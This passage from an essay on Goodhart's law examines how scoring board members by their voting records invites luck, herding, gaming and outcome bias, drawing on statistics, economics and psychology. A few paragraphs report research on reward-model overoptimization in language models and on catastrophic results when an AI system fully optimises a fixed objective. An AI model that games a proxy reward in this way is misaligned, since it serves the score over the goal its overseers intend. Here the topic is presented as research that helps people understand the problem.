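An extreme record may also come from a different kind of judge. Suppose eight of the twelve members consider each application on its merits and are right 70 per cent of the time. The other four each follow a single rule, such as backing anything that involves new technology. They are right 90 per cent of the time in periods that suit the rule and 40 per cent of the time in periods that don't. If both kinds of period are equally common and each lasts for 50 votes, the rule-followers average 65 per cent, so they are the worse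 judges. A member who was right in 80 per cent of the votes in one period has a 91 per cent probability of being one of the eight who consider the merits. But a member who was right in 90 per cent of them has a 99 per cent probability of being a rule-follower, so beyond some point a better record is evidence of worse judgement.

Management researchers Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue from a formal model that someone who correctly predicts an extreme event, such as a huge commercial hit, may well be a poor forecaster. Denrell and Liu (2012) make the wider case in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*. Reckless people have the most extreme results, but they need not explain all of this. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) show that the average skill of those who survive selection can rise and later fall even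 in a model where skill is unrelated to risk-taking.

### Votes that help themselves come true

The causal mechanism occurs when someone intervenes on the metric, or on something that influences it, and so changes the relation that made it informative. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of two school tests whose scores are correlated, partly because some pupils are better at taking tests in general. If a teacher trains everybody in test-taking, that skill no longer varies much between pupils, and scores on one test predict scores on the other less well.

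The foundation could do the same thing by giving every member an excellent staff briefing before each vote. Everyone's hit rate would rise, and most of the remaining differences would be luck. The records would then be less useful for telling Alice from Bob, although the board would make better decisions.

Approval can itself bring success. A grant pays for staff and may attract other donors, while a rejected project may fail for lack of money. Suppose a typical project succeeds 60 per cent of the time if the foundation funds it and 40 per cent if it doesn't, and the board learns the outcome either way. A member who votes by tossing a coin will be right 60 per cent of the time if they always get their way, and 40 per cent if they never do. Under weighted voting, members with good records get their way more often, so a good record partly sustains itself.

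Publishing the records could strengthen the effect. If other funders know that Alice is usually right, they may fund whatever she supports, and those projects will then succeed partly because she supported them. Keeping her record private would stop outsiders from following it, but the foundation's own grants would still affect which projects succeed.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, simulated a feedback loop in content recommendation. A program recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the user has already seen, and the test used to choose the program underestimates that drift. Across 100,000 versions of the program, test scores had a correlation of 0.8 with true scores. The version with the best test score, 61,099, had a true score of 986, while the highest true score was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say this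 toy example is not compelling evidence about practice. It does show that the candidate with the best test score can perform terribly even when test scores and true scores are highly correlated across all candidates.

### Members with aims of their own

The adversarial mechanism requires a second party whose goals differ from the regulator's. Manheim and Garrabrant describe one version in which the regulator offers no incentive, but the other party knows how the regulator will choose. The regulator's metric is its goal plus some irrelevant quantity X, and the other party selects for its own goal multiplied by X.

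On the board, X could be how easy a member's applications are. Suppose a faction gets the easy applications assigned to the members loyal to it. Loyalty previously had nothing to do with hit rates, but now the loyal members have the highest hit rates. When the foundation gives extra weight to members with high hit rates, it unintentionally gives the faction more power.

In the other version, the regulator creates the motive by rewarding the metric, so the agent pursues a high score in addition to its existing goals. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly legendary episode in which British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed cobras. The agent looks for something that affects the score and that the regulator overlooked or assumed would stay fixed. Because grant agreements define success, a board member might argue for undemanding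 milestones in every project he or she voted for. Members could also choose their votes with the score in mind, for instance by abstaining whenever they are unsure.

Only this fourth mechanism requires anyone to act on their private aims. If twelve honest people never think about their records, the one with the best record will still have been lucky. Their records will also be a poor guide to unusual proposals, and the grants they approve will still help cause the successes they get credit for. Some adversarial patterns can also arise innocently, since abstaining outside their own field raises a member's hit rate whether they do it out of modesty or to protect their record.

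A foundation could make gaming harder by keeping the formula secret, as some employers do with the measures they use to assess staff. Secrecy would be difficult on a board whose members deliver the verdicts and can see whose votes prevail.

### Does the name fit?

Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that their categories don't match what Goodhart originally discussed. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an online reply to Garrabrant's scheme, goes further and argues that regressional error isn't Goodhart's law. The post uses Garrabrant's example of choosing basketball players by height. Taller people are better at basketball on average, but the tallest person available probably won't be the best player. Height was already an imperfect measure of ability, and selecting players by height doesn't make it less accurate, so no statistical regularity has collapsed. The post suggests keeping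 the name for failures beyond the error that an imperfect correlation makes inevitable.

This is historically correct. Goodhart was describing relations that broke down when central banks tried to use them, which is different from noise around a stable relation. But noise can look very much like a breakdown, and it may have done so with the monetary aggregates that central banks chose because they had fit past data well.

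The correlation also weakens among high scorers, as the post briefly acknowledges. Suppose, as before, that true hit rates in a large organisation have a standard deviation of 5 points and luck adds noise with a standard deviation of 6.5 points. The correlation between record and ability is 0.61 across all members, but only 0.35 among the quarter with the best records. An auditor who checked only the leading members would find the records much less informative than they had seemed, and might blame gaming. An organisation should work out how large a decline luck alone would produce before attributing one to people's behaviour.

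The post also criticizes "adversarial" as too broad, and suggests separating cases where an agent corrupts the information that reaches the regulator from cases where the incentives themselves are misaligned. Manheim replied that failures involving several agents are the same as the single-agent failures, but caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination. If so, "adversarial" identifies who started a failure but not how it works. For example, the member who argues for easy milestones is manipulating the metric, which is a causal failure with a motive.

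This complaint matters more to anyone designing a voting scheme than the one about regressional error, because different kinds of gaming need different remedies. Members can choose which votes to cast, and they can influence how the board judges those votes and what happens to the projects. Compulsory voting would prevent strategic abstention, and an outside jury would prevent members from judging themselves leniently, but neither would stop an engineer from quietly neglecting a design they had voted against.

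### When harder selection does harm

A board that can classify these failures still needs to know how strongly it can rely on its records before the results get worse. In recent mathematical work on this question, El-Mhamdi and Hoang start from the regressional model, M = G + error, and ask what happens when a selector accepts a shrinking top fraction of candidates. If errors are independent of the goal, the answer depends on the tails of the distributions, meaning how often very large values occur.

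When errors are normally distributed, very large ones are extremely rare, and the correlation between metric and goal among the top candidates approaches zero only very slowly as selection tightens. Large errors are much more common when they follow a power law. If the goal also has a limited range, a sufficiently high score almost always reflects a huge error. The correlation among the top candidates then becomes negative. As selection tightens, the average value of the goal rises at first, then falls sharply and returns to what it would be with no selection. As a rough guide for such cases, El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that a selector whose metric has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal should accept at least the top 49 per cent. With a correlation of 0.99, the minimum is 14 per cent.

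Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that errors are independent of the goal. They define four outcomes according to what happens as the selector demands ever higher values of the metric:

| Outcome | Correlation between metric and goal among those selected | Average value of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
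| Benign | Falls to zero | Rises to its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of the maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

The earlier paper uses "strong" for any case where the correlation turns negative, so the labels aren't interchangeable. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that if goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the effect is benign even when the two are correlated. They also construct an example with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest when the goal is smallest. In that example, selecting on the metric drives the goal to its minimum.

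Luck in a voting record is close to the benign case. A hit rate is an average over many votes, and if the votes are roughly independent, its errors are approximately normal. A board that relies on the member with the best record may gain little, but luck alone won't leave it worse off on average than picking a member at random. But the rule-followers in the earlier example all gain together when their rule suits the times, and their errors are neither normal nor independent from one vote to the next.

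The value of a member's votes can have heavy tails even though a hit rate can't exceed 100 per cent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, though they call the idea speculative, that the danger in such a case may depend on which tail of the goal is thicker. A foundation with a few enormous successes would mostly risk missing them. A bank could fare worse, because a loan officer might have a nearly perfect record on loans that are almost always repaid but occasionally ruin the lender.

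The best-known measurements of over-selection come from an OpenAI study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). A language model wrote n answers to a prompt, and the researchers kept the one that a small scoring model rated highest. A larger scoring model stood in for human judges as the true standard. As n increased, the true score rose and then fell, and a curve fitted for n up to 1,000 also predicted the results up to 60,000. Normally distributed noise could not have caused the fall, which the researchers attributed mainly to extremal error. In a larger experiment of the same kind, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that the peak true score grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the scoring model. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000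 raises that square root by only 40 per cent. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, picking the best of n answers avoids the most severe collapse, which a standard form of reinforcement learning does not.

Picking the best of twelve board members is much weaker selection than picking the best of 60,000 answers. But members can apply much stronger selection than the board does, by trying different voting habits over hundreds of votes and keeping the ones that raise their scores.

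*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies the limiting case of an extremely capable AI system that fully optimises a fixed measure of outcomes. It gives conditions under which the result is catastrophic unless the measure contains an impractical amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe and limited optimisation is valuable. These theorems don't apply directly to a committee, but they lend some support to using modest or capped vote weights rather than letting the member with the best record decide everything.

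Majka and El-Mhamdi say they have not yet considered settings with malicious or adversarial players, so their results apply most directly to a board whose members ignore their scores.

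## Economic models of people who protect a reputation

Economists have been modelling people who care about their scores since the early 1980s. In a typical model, an expert makes decisions, and an observer, such as an employer or the public, tries to infer the expert's ability from them. The expert has *career concerns*, meaning they want to look able to whoever decides their future pay, post or influence. These concerns can affect the expert's choices even if the observer offers no bonus and publishes no score.

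In most of these models, the observer knows what the expert is tempted to do and allows for it. A formula that turns hit rates into vote weights doesn't adjust for these temptations, so some tricks that would fail against the observer would work on the H Foundation.

### Working to look able

The standard model comes from the economist Bengt Holmström, who circulated it in 1982 and published it in 1999 as *Managerial Incentive Problems*. A manager's output each year is the sum of ability, effort and luck. Employers see the output but not its parts. The manager knows their own effort, but nobody, including the manager, knows their ability. Employers compete to hire the manager, so they pay what they expect the manager to produce. Good results this year therefore raise next year's pay, and the manager works harder than they would if their future pay were fixed.

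Employers know that a manager works harder to seem more able, so they subtract the output they expect from that effort before they estimate ability. In equilibrium the effort doesn't mislead employers, but the manager has to keep it up because they would take a drop in output as a sign of low ability.

The incentive is strongest for newcomers. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the standard deviation is 5 points for true hit rates on a board and 6.5 points for luck over 50 votes. If reading applications more carefully adds a point to a new member's hit rate over those votes, a sensible observer will raise their estimate of the member's ability by 0.37 points. For a member with 350 judged votes, an extra point over the next 50 will raise the estimate by only 0.10. Holmström found that effort falls as employers learn a manager's ability, unless ability keeps changing so that there is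 always more to learn. This is an argument for giving old votes less weight, as participants in the histocracy thread suggested for other reasons.

In *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, Heinsalu (2018) corrected some mathematical errors in this part of the original paper and found that the results stay qualitatively the same.

Career concerns help the employer here because the manager can look able only by producing more. But Holmström pointed out that the manager's interest in the return to their reputation may be only weakly related to the firm's interest in the return on its money. These interests can differ widely when the manager chooses which projects to back.

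### Safe projects and extra homework

*Managerial Conservatism, Project Choice, and Debt* (Hirshleifer and Thakor, 1992) models a manager who chooses projects for a firm's shareholders and can be fired by them. Lenders supply part of the money. The paper assumes that a visible failure hurts the manager's reputation more than a large payoff helps it, and finds that a manager who is building a reputation prefers relatively safe projects. Charlie, the cautious board member, faced the same incentive, but this model adds lenders, who benefit from the manager's caution.

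Suppose a firm owes its lenders 100. It can choose a project that returns 120 for certain or a gamble that has a 40 per cent chance of returning 240 and otherwise returns nothing. The gamble is worse, returning 96 on average. But the shareholders keep whatever is left after the debt, which is 20 from the safe project and an average of 0.4 × 140 = 56 from the gamble, so they prefer the gamble. Lenders who foresee this will charge more or refuse to lend. If the manager fears failing in public and will choose the safe project anyway, lenders don't need to do either. Hirshleifer and Thakor conclude that a manager's conservatism can make even the shareholders better off, because it allows the firm to borrow more.

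A score that makes people cautious may therefore suit an organisation that has to reassure creditors. The H Foundation gives away its own money, so it would have the drawbacks of caution without this benefit.

According to Hirshleifer's (1993) review of this literature, *Managerial Reputation and Corporate Investment Decisions*, managers who protect a reputation imitate the best managers and avoid what the worst ones do. They also try to improve short-term indicators of success, and to bring good news forward and delay bad news. A board member could time news this way by asking for an early verdict on a grant that is going well and arguing that a struggling one needs another year. If members can time the verdicts, hit rates will be too high at any given moment, and members with many unfinished projects will look best.

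Concern for reputation can also make people do too much research. In *Managerial Career Concerns and Investments in Information* (2001), a manager decides how carefully to evaluate a project before investing. More able managers are more likely to have a good project available, and the market judges ability by how projects turn out. The manager still makes the efficient choice between accepting and rejecting, but spends too much on evaluation when the market sees payoffs only for accepted projects. For example, suppose a consultant's report costs 3 and lowers the chance of wasting a grant of 100 from 10 per cent to 8. The report saves the foundation 2 on average, so it isn't worth buying. A member whose failures are public, but whose rejected proposals are never followed up, may want it anyway because it would improve the member's hit rate at the foundation's expense.

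### Copying the previous vote

Many boards vote by going round the table, so later members hear the earlier votes. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) shows that managers who see an earlier decision may copy it and ignore substantive private information of their own. This is inefficient for society but rational for managers who care about their reputations. In the model, two managers decide one after the other whether to invest, and neither knows whether either of them is able. Each receives a private signal about the investment, which is informative only if the manager is able. Employers in the labour market see both decisions and later learn whether the investment was profitable.

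Suppose Alice and Bob vote in turn on an application that is equally likely to succeed or fail. Each has an even chance of being able. An able member's private impression is right 80 per cent of the time, and anyone else's is right half the time. Alice has a favourable impression and votes yes, but Bob has an unfavourable one. The table gives an observer's estimate of the probability that Bob is able, where the observer thinks both members vote according to their impressions. In the last column, two able members always form the same impression, even when it is wrong, perhaps because they notice the same misleading figures.

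| Bob's vote turns out | If impressions are independent | If able members form the same impression |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and Alice was right too | 62% | 65% |
| Right, and Alice was wrong | 62% | 53% |
| Wrong, and Alice was wrong too | 29% | 46% |
| Wrong, and Alice was right | 29% | 13% |

Bob's bad impression cancels out Alice's good one, so he thinks the project has an even chance. If impressions are independent, he can expect a reputation of 45 per cent whichever way he votes, so he has no reason to copy her. If able members form the same impression, he can expect 56 per cent by voting yes and 33 per cent by voting no, so he votes yes. Two able people could make the same mistake, so being wrong with Alice would hurt his reputation less than being wrong alone.

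Scharfstein and Stein concluded that herding requires able managers to make correlated mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, show that this requirement holds only because Scharfstein and Stein picked starting odds that leave the second manager indifferent. In the example, those odds are 50 per cent. Suppose instead that applications of this kind succeed 55 per cent of the time and that impressions are independent. Bob's doubts cancel out Alice's approval, so he again puts the chance of success at 55 per cent. Voting yes gives him an expected reputation of 47 per cent and voting no gives him 43 per cent, so he copies her.

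This can cost the foundation money. Suppose the grant costs 60, a success is worth 100, and the grant needs both votes. The project is worth funding only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent, so the foundation wants Bob to vote no when he has doubts. He has doubts about 44 per cent of the applications that Alice supports, and funding those applications loses the foundation an average of 5 each.

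Bob's record improves, however. If he followed his own impressions, he would be right 65 per cent of the time. By copying Alice whenever she votes yes, he is right on 69 per cent of those applications. An observer who understood what he was doing would give him no credit for them. HonoreDB's formula would give someone with a 69 per cent hit rate about 13 per cent more weight than someone with 65. (When Alice votes no, the starting odds no longer push Bob towards her side, and he does best to follow his own impression.)

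Ottaviani and Sørensen show that herding eventually starts in a longer sequence of voters with independent impressions, whatever the starting odds. On a board of twelve, only the first few votes might reflect any independent judgement. A simultaneous ballot would prevent members from copying earlier votes, though they could still guess how their colleagues will vote.

Copying doesn't prove that somebody is protecting a reputation. In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani and colleagues, modelled investors who care only about profit and copy one another because earlier choices contain useful evidence. Suppose the grant cost only 40 and the starting odds were even. If Bob cared only about the foundation, he would vote yes after Alice did, despite his doubts, because a 50 per cent chance would be good enough. The third member would then learn nothing from his vote. If Bob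 cared only about his reputation, he would have no reason to hide his doubts, as the first column of the table shows, and the third member could learn from them. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that concern for reputation can sometimes improve how a group combines its information.

It is not clear which members are most likely to herd. *The delegated portfolio management problem* (2009) models fund managers and describes conditions under which those with good reputations pay for their own research and those with poor reputations copy. But in the earlier arithmetic on protecting an average, Charlie, who had the best record, was the most reluctant to take a chance. The two results concern different choices, so a member with a good record might do more research than anyone else and still refuse to vote for a project that could fail. The 2009 model also suggests that making funds disclose their holdings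 more often protects investors but makes copying easier.

### What the observer should see

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, asks when an employer benefits from knowing less about what an expert did. The expert receives a private signal about which action is right, then chooses an action, and wants the employer to think they are capable. The employer might see the action, its consequence, or both.

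If the employer sees only whether the decision turned out well, the expert can look able only by being right, and so has a reason to use the signal. But Prat finds that if the employer sees the action, the expert may ignore a useful signal and do what people would expect an able expert to do. The employer then gets worse decisions and has more difficulty telling which experts are able.

Suppose that half of the foundation's applications are good. Half the board members are able, but no member knows which ones. All members recognise 75 per cent of the bad applications, while able members recognise 95 per cent of the good ones and the others recognise 55 per cent. Bob has a bad impression of an application, so it has a 75 per cent chance of being bad. The next table gives the reputation he can expect from each vote if the observer again thinks he votes according to his impression.

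| What the observer sees | Bob votes yes | Bob votes no |
|---|---|---|
| Only whether Bob's vote was right | 37% | 50% |
| Bob's vote and how the application turned out | 53% | 40% |

Bob votes no, as the foundation would want, when the observer sees only whether he was right, but he votes yes when the observer also sees his vote. All members are equally good at rejecting bad applications, so his vote on a bad one doesn't affect how able he looks. But able members hardly ever reject a good one, so doing that would badly hurt his reputation. Bob therefore votes yes whatever he thinks, and so does every other member. The share of correct votes falls from 75 to 50 per cent, and nobody can tell from the votes who is able.

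This happens because able members are better only at recognising good applications. If they were better at recognising bad ones by the same margin, letting an observer see both the votes and the outcomes would do no harm. Prat gives a necessary and sufficient condition on the expert's signals for the employer to be worse off when it sees the expert's actions.

Prat also finds that the two kinds of transparency are complements, so seeing actions is more useful to an employer who sees consequences too. Suppose 70 per cent of applications are good and half the members are able. Able members judge both good and bad applications correctly 90 per cent of the time, and other members do so 60 per cent of the time. If outsiders see the votes but never learn the outcomes, they should put the chance that a member is able at 55 per cent after a yes and 42.5 per cent after a no. Members will therefore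 approve everything, including applications they think are more likely bad than good. If outsiders learn the outcome of every application, members do best to vote for whichever verdict they think is more likely right.

A foundation could apply this result by keeping votes secret until the outcomes are known, or by having a clerk keep them permanently secret and report only how many of each member's votes were right. The second option is close to the first row of the table. But it would not help David with his speculative projects, because the employer in this kind of model wants the expert to be right as often as possible and the foundation does not. Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to notice a member who abstains from all the difficult cases.

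As evidence, Prat cites the finding that mutual funds consistently outperform pension funds. The theory could explain this if pension-fund clients watch individual investments more closely, while mutual-fund investors mostly look at returns. The two kinds of fund also differ in other ways, so the comparison is consistent with the theory but does not test it. Experimenters have since tested some of these models in the laboratory.

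### Committees that close ranks

Gilat Levy's *Decision Making in Committees* (2007) compares committees that publish each member's vote with committees that publish only the decision. The members have private information about the right decision and want outsiders to think they are competent. Levy finds that when votes are secret, members lean towards the option that the voting rule already favours.

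When a committee votes in secret and a reform needs everyone's support, a no vote is safer for a member's reputation. If the reform passes, outsiders know that every member voted for it and will blame them all if it turns out badly. If the committee rejects it, outsiders can't tell who voted no. Levy concludes that committees that publish their votes are more likely to accept reforms, but she also finds that secrecy combined with the right voting rule may lead to better decisions than openness. How public a foundation should make its votes therefore depends partly on how many votes a grant needs.

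Bauke Visser and Otto Swank, in *On Committees of Experts* (2007), add a discussion before the vote. The committee members care about the value of a project and about appearing well informed. They start with the same view of how promising the project is, but each has some private information about its consequences. Visser and Swank find that concern for reputation makes the committee present a united front, even when members have disagreed in private.

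Committee members who want to appear able gain by settling disagreements in private and voting the same way, because well-informed people tend to reach the same conclusion. Suppose an able member is always right, any other member is right half the time, and each of two members has an even chance of being able. If outsiders learn that the two agreed, they should think each has a 60 per cent chance of being able. If they learn that the two disagreed, the chance is only 33 per cent, because at least one of them must have been guessing.

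This is a serious problem for histocracy. If all twelve members vote the same way every time, they have the same hit rate, and the foundation can't tell whether Alice or Bob has better judgment. Recording each member's opinion before the discussion would help, as long as the members didn't talk beforehand. Economists have used central-bank transcripts to study what happens when a committee's private discussions become public.

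Visser and Swank also find that reputation makes the unconventional decision more attractive. Committee members with conflicting information tend to fall back on the conventional choice, so choosing something else suggests that they all learned something in its favour. This is the opposite of what Hirshleifer and Thakor predict. The difference depends largely on what outsiders have seen when they form an opinion. In Visser and Swank's model, outsiders judge the committee by its decision, and an unconventional one makes the members look well informed. If outsiders wait for the results, an unconventional decision that fails will make the members look bad. A board that worries about tomorrow's newspaper may therefore be too willing to make unconventional decisions, while one that worries about a review in five years may be too reluctant.

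### When only part of the job has a score

Besides voting, a board member may advise funded projects, find new applicants and tell colleagues about problems they notice. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied jobs like this in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, an employer pays a worker who chooses how to divide their attention between several tasks. The employer can measure performance well on some tasks and badly or not at all on others.

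If two tasks compete for a worker's attention, a stronger reward for one makes the other relatively less attractive. When the employer can't measure the second task, the worker will neglect it. Holmström and Milgrom show that the best contract may therefore offer no reward for measured performance, even if the measure is very accurate. Their best-known example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which might lead teachers to focus on basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

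Suppose a member gives the foundation ten hours a week, and the value of the work on each task is the square root of the hours spent on it, so each extra hour adds less than the one before. Without a score, the member spends five hours judging applications and five advising grantees, for a total value of √5 + √5 ≈ 4.47. The foundation then starts weighting votes by hit rate. The member now works twelve hours, eleven on applications and one with grantees, for a total value of √11 + √1 ≈ 4.32. The foundation gets less value overall, even though the member works longer and judges applications better.

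The result holds only if the worker would do a reasonable amount of unmeasured work without extra pay. If board members would never advise grantees anyway, scoring their votes would take no time away from advice. The result also requires that time spent on one task come at the expense of the other. If advising grantees made members better at judging applications, the score might encourage both.

Holmström and Milgrom's other remedy is to redesign the jobs. An employer can put easily measured tasks in one job with strong rewards and hard-to-measure tasks in another with weak rewards. The foundation could score one group of people who only judge applications, while others work with grantees and have no score to protect. The scored group would then know less about how grants work out in practice, which might make its judgement worse.

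### Passing a test while knowing nothing

The earlier models assume that a long enough record can reveal ability if experts report honestly. Some theorists have studied whether a test can expose somebody who knows nothing about the subject but knows exactly how the test works. In their models, experts state probabilities instead of voting yes or no.

A natural test is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if about 70 per cent of the projects they give a 70 per cent chance succeed, and similarly for every other figure they use. If half of all projects succeed, someone who knows only that can pass by saying "50 per cent" every time. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster can pass without even this knowledge, because a method that uses only past outcomes can come arbitrarily close to perfect calibration in the long run, whatever the sequence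 of outcomes.

The forecaster has to choose some forecasts at random. If the forecaster followed a fixed rule, an opponent who knew it could make a project succeed whenever the forecast was below 50 per cent and fail otherwise. If the forecasts are partly random, the opponent can't know the next one in advance.

The game theorist Sergiu Hart found a short argument for why randomizing is enough for a forecaster to be calibrated. In his argument, an opponent picks the outcomes, perhaps at random, and tries to make the forecaster fail. If the forecaster knew the opponent's plan, they could announce the true probability each time and would be calibrated over a long game. The minimax theorem, a basic result about games between two opponents, applies if the game has a fixed length and the forecasts come from a finite list. It implies that the forecaster can do equally well without knowing the opponent's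 plan, by choosing a suitable random plan of their own that works against every possible sequence of outcomes.

Alvaro Sandroni's *The Reproducible Properties of Correct Forecasts* (2003) extended the result to any test that is decided after a fixed number of outcomes and that someone who knows the true probabilities is very likely to pass, whatever those probabilities are. Sandroni proved that a person who knows nothing can be just as likely to pass by choosing forecasts at random in a particular way. The argument is much the same, with "passes the test" in place of "is calibrated".

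Sandroni's theorem covers only tests that real experts pass whatever they have to predict, so it does not apply to a minimum hit rate. Suppose the foundation required members to be right 80 per cent of the time. A member who knew every project's exact probability of success would still fail if most of the projects had close to even chances. A minimum hit rate can therefore catch some people who know nothing, but it will also fail experts who take on applications whose outcomes are hard to predict.

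Comparing two experts makes the problem much easier. In *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008), Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein study a pair in which only one expert knows the true probabilities. Their test picks the expert whose forecasts gave the actual outcomes a higher probability. For any desired level of confidence, the test can identify the informed expert after a fixed number of outcomes, unless the other's forecasts have been nearly as good.

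Suppose half the foundation's projects have an 80 per cent chance of success and half have a 20 per cent chance. Alice can tell which are which, and Bob says "50 per cent" every time. Both are calibrated. In a typical run of 20 projects, the result Alice thinks likelier will happen 16 times. Alice assigns that sequence of results about 47 times the probability that Bob does (1.6¹⁶ × 0.4⁴).

In *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (2008), Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart propose a different test, which checks each expert's calibration separately for each forecast the other expert made. Bob fails because about 80 per cent of projects succeed when he says 50 per cent and Alice says 80. A true expert passes whatever the others do. When a true expert is present, a false expert fails for all but a small (in a technical sense) set of possible true probabilities. In practice, the experts would have to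 submit their forecasts at the same time, or Bob could copy Alice's.

These theorems show that a suitable random strategy exists, but not that ordinary people use it or could easily find it, so they do not imply that most good records are fake. They also concern tests that assume nothing about the world, whereas a foundation usually knows roughly what share of its projects succeed and which kinds do better. A forecaster who had to explain their figures to the board would struggle to justify choosing them at random.

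For a real board, short records are a more immediate problem than clever impostors. Suppose a member gives each of ten projects a 70 per cent chance of success, and those probabilities are exactly right. If the projects succeed or fail independently, there is still a 15 per cent chance that five or fewer will succeed. Foster and Vohra's guarantee also holds only in the long run, so calibration over ten projects is a poor test of both the expert and the impostor.

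## Experiments on judging and rewarding decisions

David, the board member whose speculative projects usually fail, would get a fairer score if the board asked how promising each project had looked beforehand. But this works only if people can judge a decision without being swayed by a result they already know, and psychologists have tested whether they can.

### Judging a decision after seeing the result

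Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked twenty undergraduates to rate a series of medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would end the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to operate. On these figures, the operation gives the man an average of 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years, against 10 without it, so the physician has a good case.

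The students rated the physician's decision on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when it killed the patient. The students had all the information the physician had, so they could learn nothing about the quality of the decision from the death. Baron and Hershey used the term "outcome bias" for judging the quality of a decision by how it turned out. Each student rated both versions of every case, and many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so the design probably understated the effect.

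It is sometimes reasonable to take account of the outcome, because a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey tried to rule this out by stating all the probabilities, and in a later experiment they used simple gambles settled by a roulette wheel. A man could have $200 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students gave him 7.5 if he gambled and won, and −6.5 if he gambled and lost. If he took the $200, they gave him 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. A board could make the same error when it hears that an applicant it rejected has succeeded elsewhere.

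In the experiment closest to histocracy, students said whether they would let someone else decide for them. The 111 participants imagined that a fellow student twice chose between two decks of cards, and that they both won $20 if the next card was red. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix. In one version, the fellow student chose the unknown deck, won, switched to the half-red deck and won again. Of the 29 participants who read this, 13 became more willing to let the student decide and one became less willing. Of another 29, who read that the student made the same choices but lost both times, three became more willing and 12 less willing.

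The loser had chosen better. If every mix of cards is equally likely beforehand, the chance that the mystery deck's next card is red is about 67 per cent after a red card and 33 per cent after a black one. The winner switched from a 67 per cent chance to a 50 per cent one, while the loser switched from 33 per cent to 50 per cent. On balance, participants gave more authority to the worse decision-maker because of two lucky cards. The participants were all taking Baron's course on thinking and decision-making.

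### People who say that outcomes should not count

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students in their first experiment whether they should have taken outcomes into account. Seven said no, but their ratings still showed the bias. Four students believed they had ignored the outcomes, and all four had rated the successes higher on average.

The analysis of a later experiment included only the 29 students who said that outcomes should not count. They rated decisions 2.9 points higher after good outcomes, on the scale from −30 to 30. Most also predicted the physician's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100, and their predictions were 3.4 points higher after good outcomes. This effect is small, and the predictions were identical in 62 per cent of the paired cases, but a voting record adds up many such judgements.

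The main replication, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023), was much larger. The researchers gave the heart case to 692 people online, each of whom read only one version. They had published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. When the physician made the decision, the average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. If ratings are normally distributed, this means the average rating after a success was higher than roughly 86 per cent of the ratings after a failure. When the patient made the decision, the difference was 0.77 standard deviations.

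In the replication, 44 people said that outcomes should not count. They gave an average of 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure, a difference of 0.64 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.21 to 1.08). So people who say that outcomes should not count seem to count them anyway, but the small sample leaves the size of the effect uncertain.

Nearly everyone else thought that outcomes should count, or at least didn't reject the idea. The average answer was above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, whereas almost all the students asked in 1988 had said no. The online participants answered this question after rating the decision, so some may have been defending their rating. They also had to say whether the operation had succeeded before rating the decision, which may have made the outcome seem more important.

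FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only replication of the 1988 study, and it used a single medical scenario. The effect also appears in other settings. *Consumer Evaluations of Decision Makers When Process Conflicts with Outcome* describes experiments about a dam manager who must decide whether to hold back excess water. The researchers independently varied whether the manager's choice was correct by expected value and whether heavy rain followed, and they found strong outcome bias. Aiyer and colleagues also cite an experiment in which journal reviewers were more likely to recommend a manuscript with positive results than an otherwise identical one without them.

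For a scored board, the disagreement among judges may matter as much as the average. After the physician's failed operation, the average rating was still positive, so a majority of such judges would probably have upheld the decision. But ratings varied nearly twice as much after a failure as after a success. A board that needs a consensus, like HonoreDB's, would easily agree that its lucky approvals were right but might never agree about the unlucky ones, which would then drop out of the record. This would inflate hit rates, especially for members who often vote yes.

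Judges can reduce the bias by thinking about the decision before the result. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which drawing attention to the decision-makers' intentions reduced it. Poker players call outcome bias "resulting". Amstat News' *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (2026) describes how a group of leading players avoided it by requiring anyone who wanted to discuss a difficult hand to describe the situation without saying what they had done or how the hand had ended. A foundation's jury could similarly read the original application without being told what became of the project.

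### Paying loan officers by results

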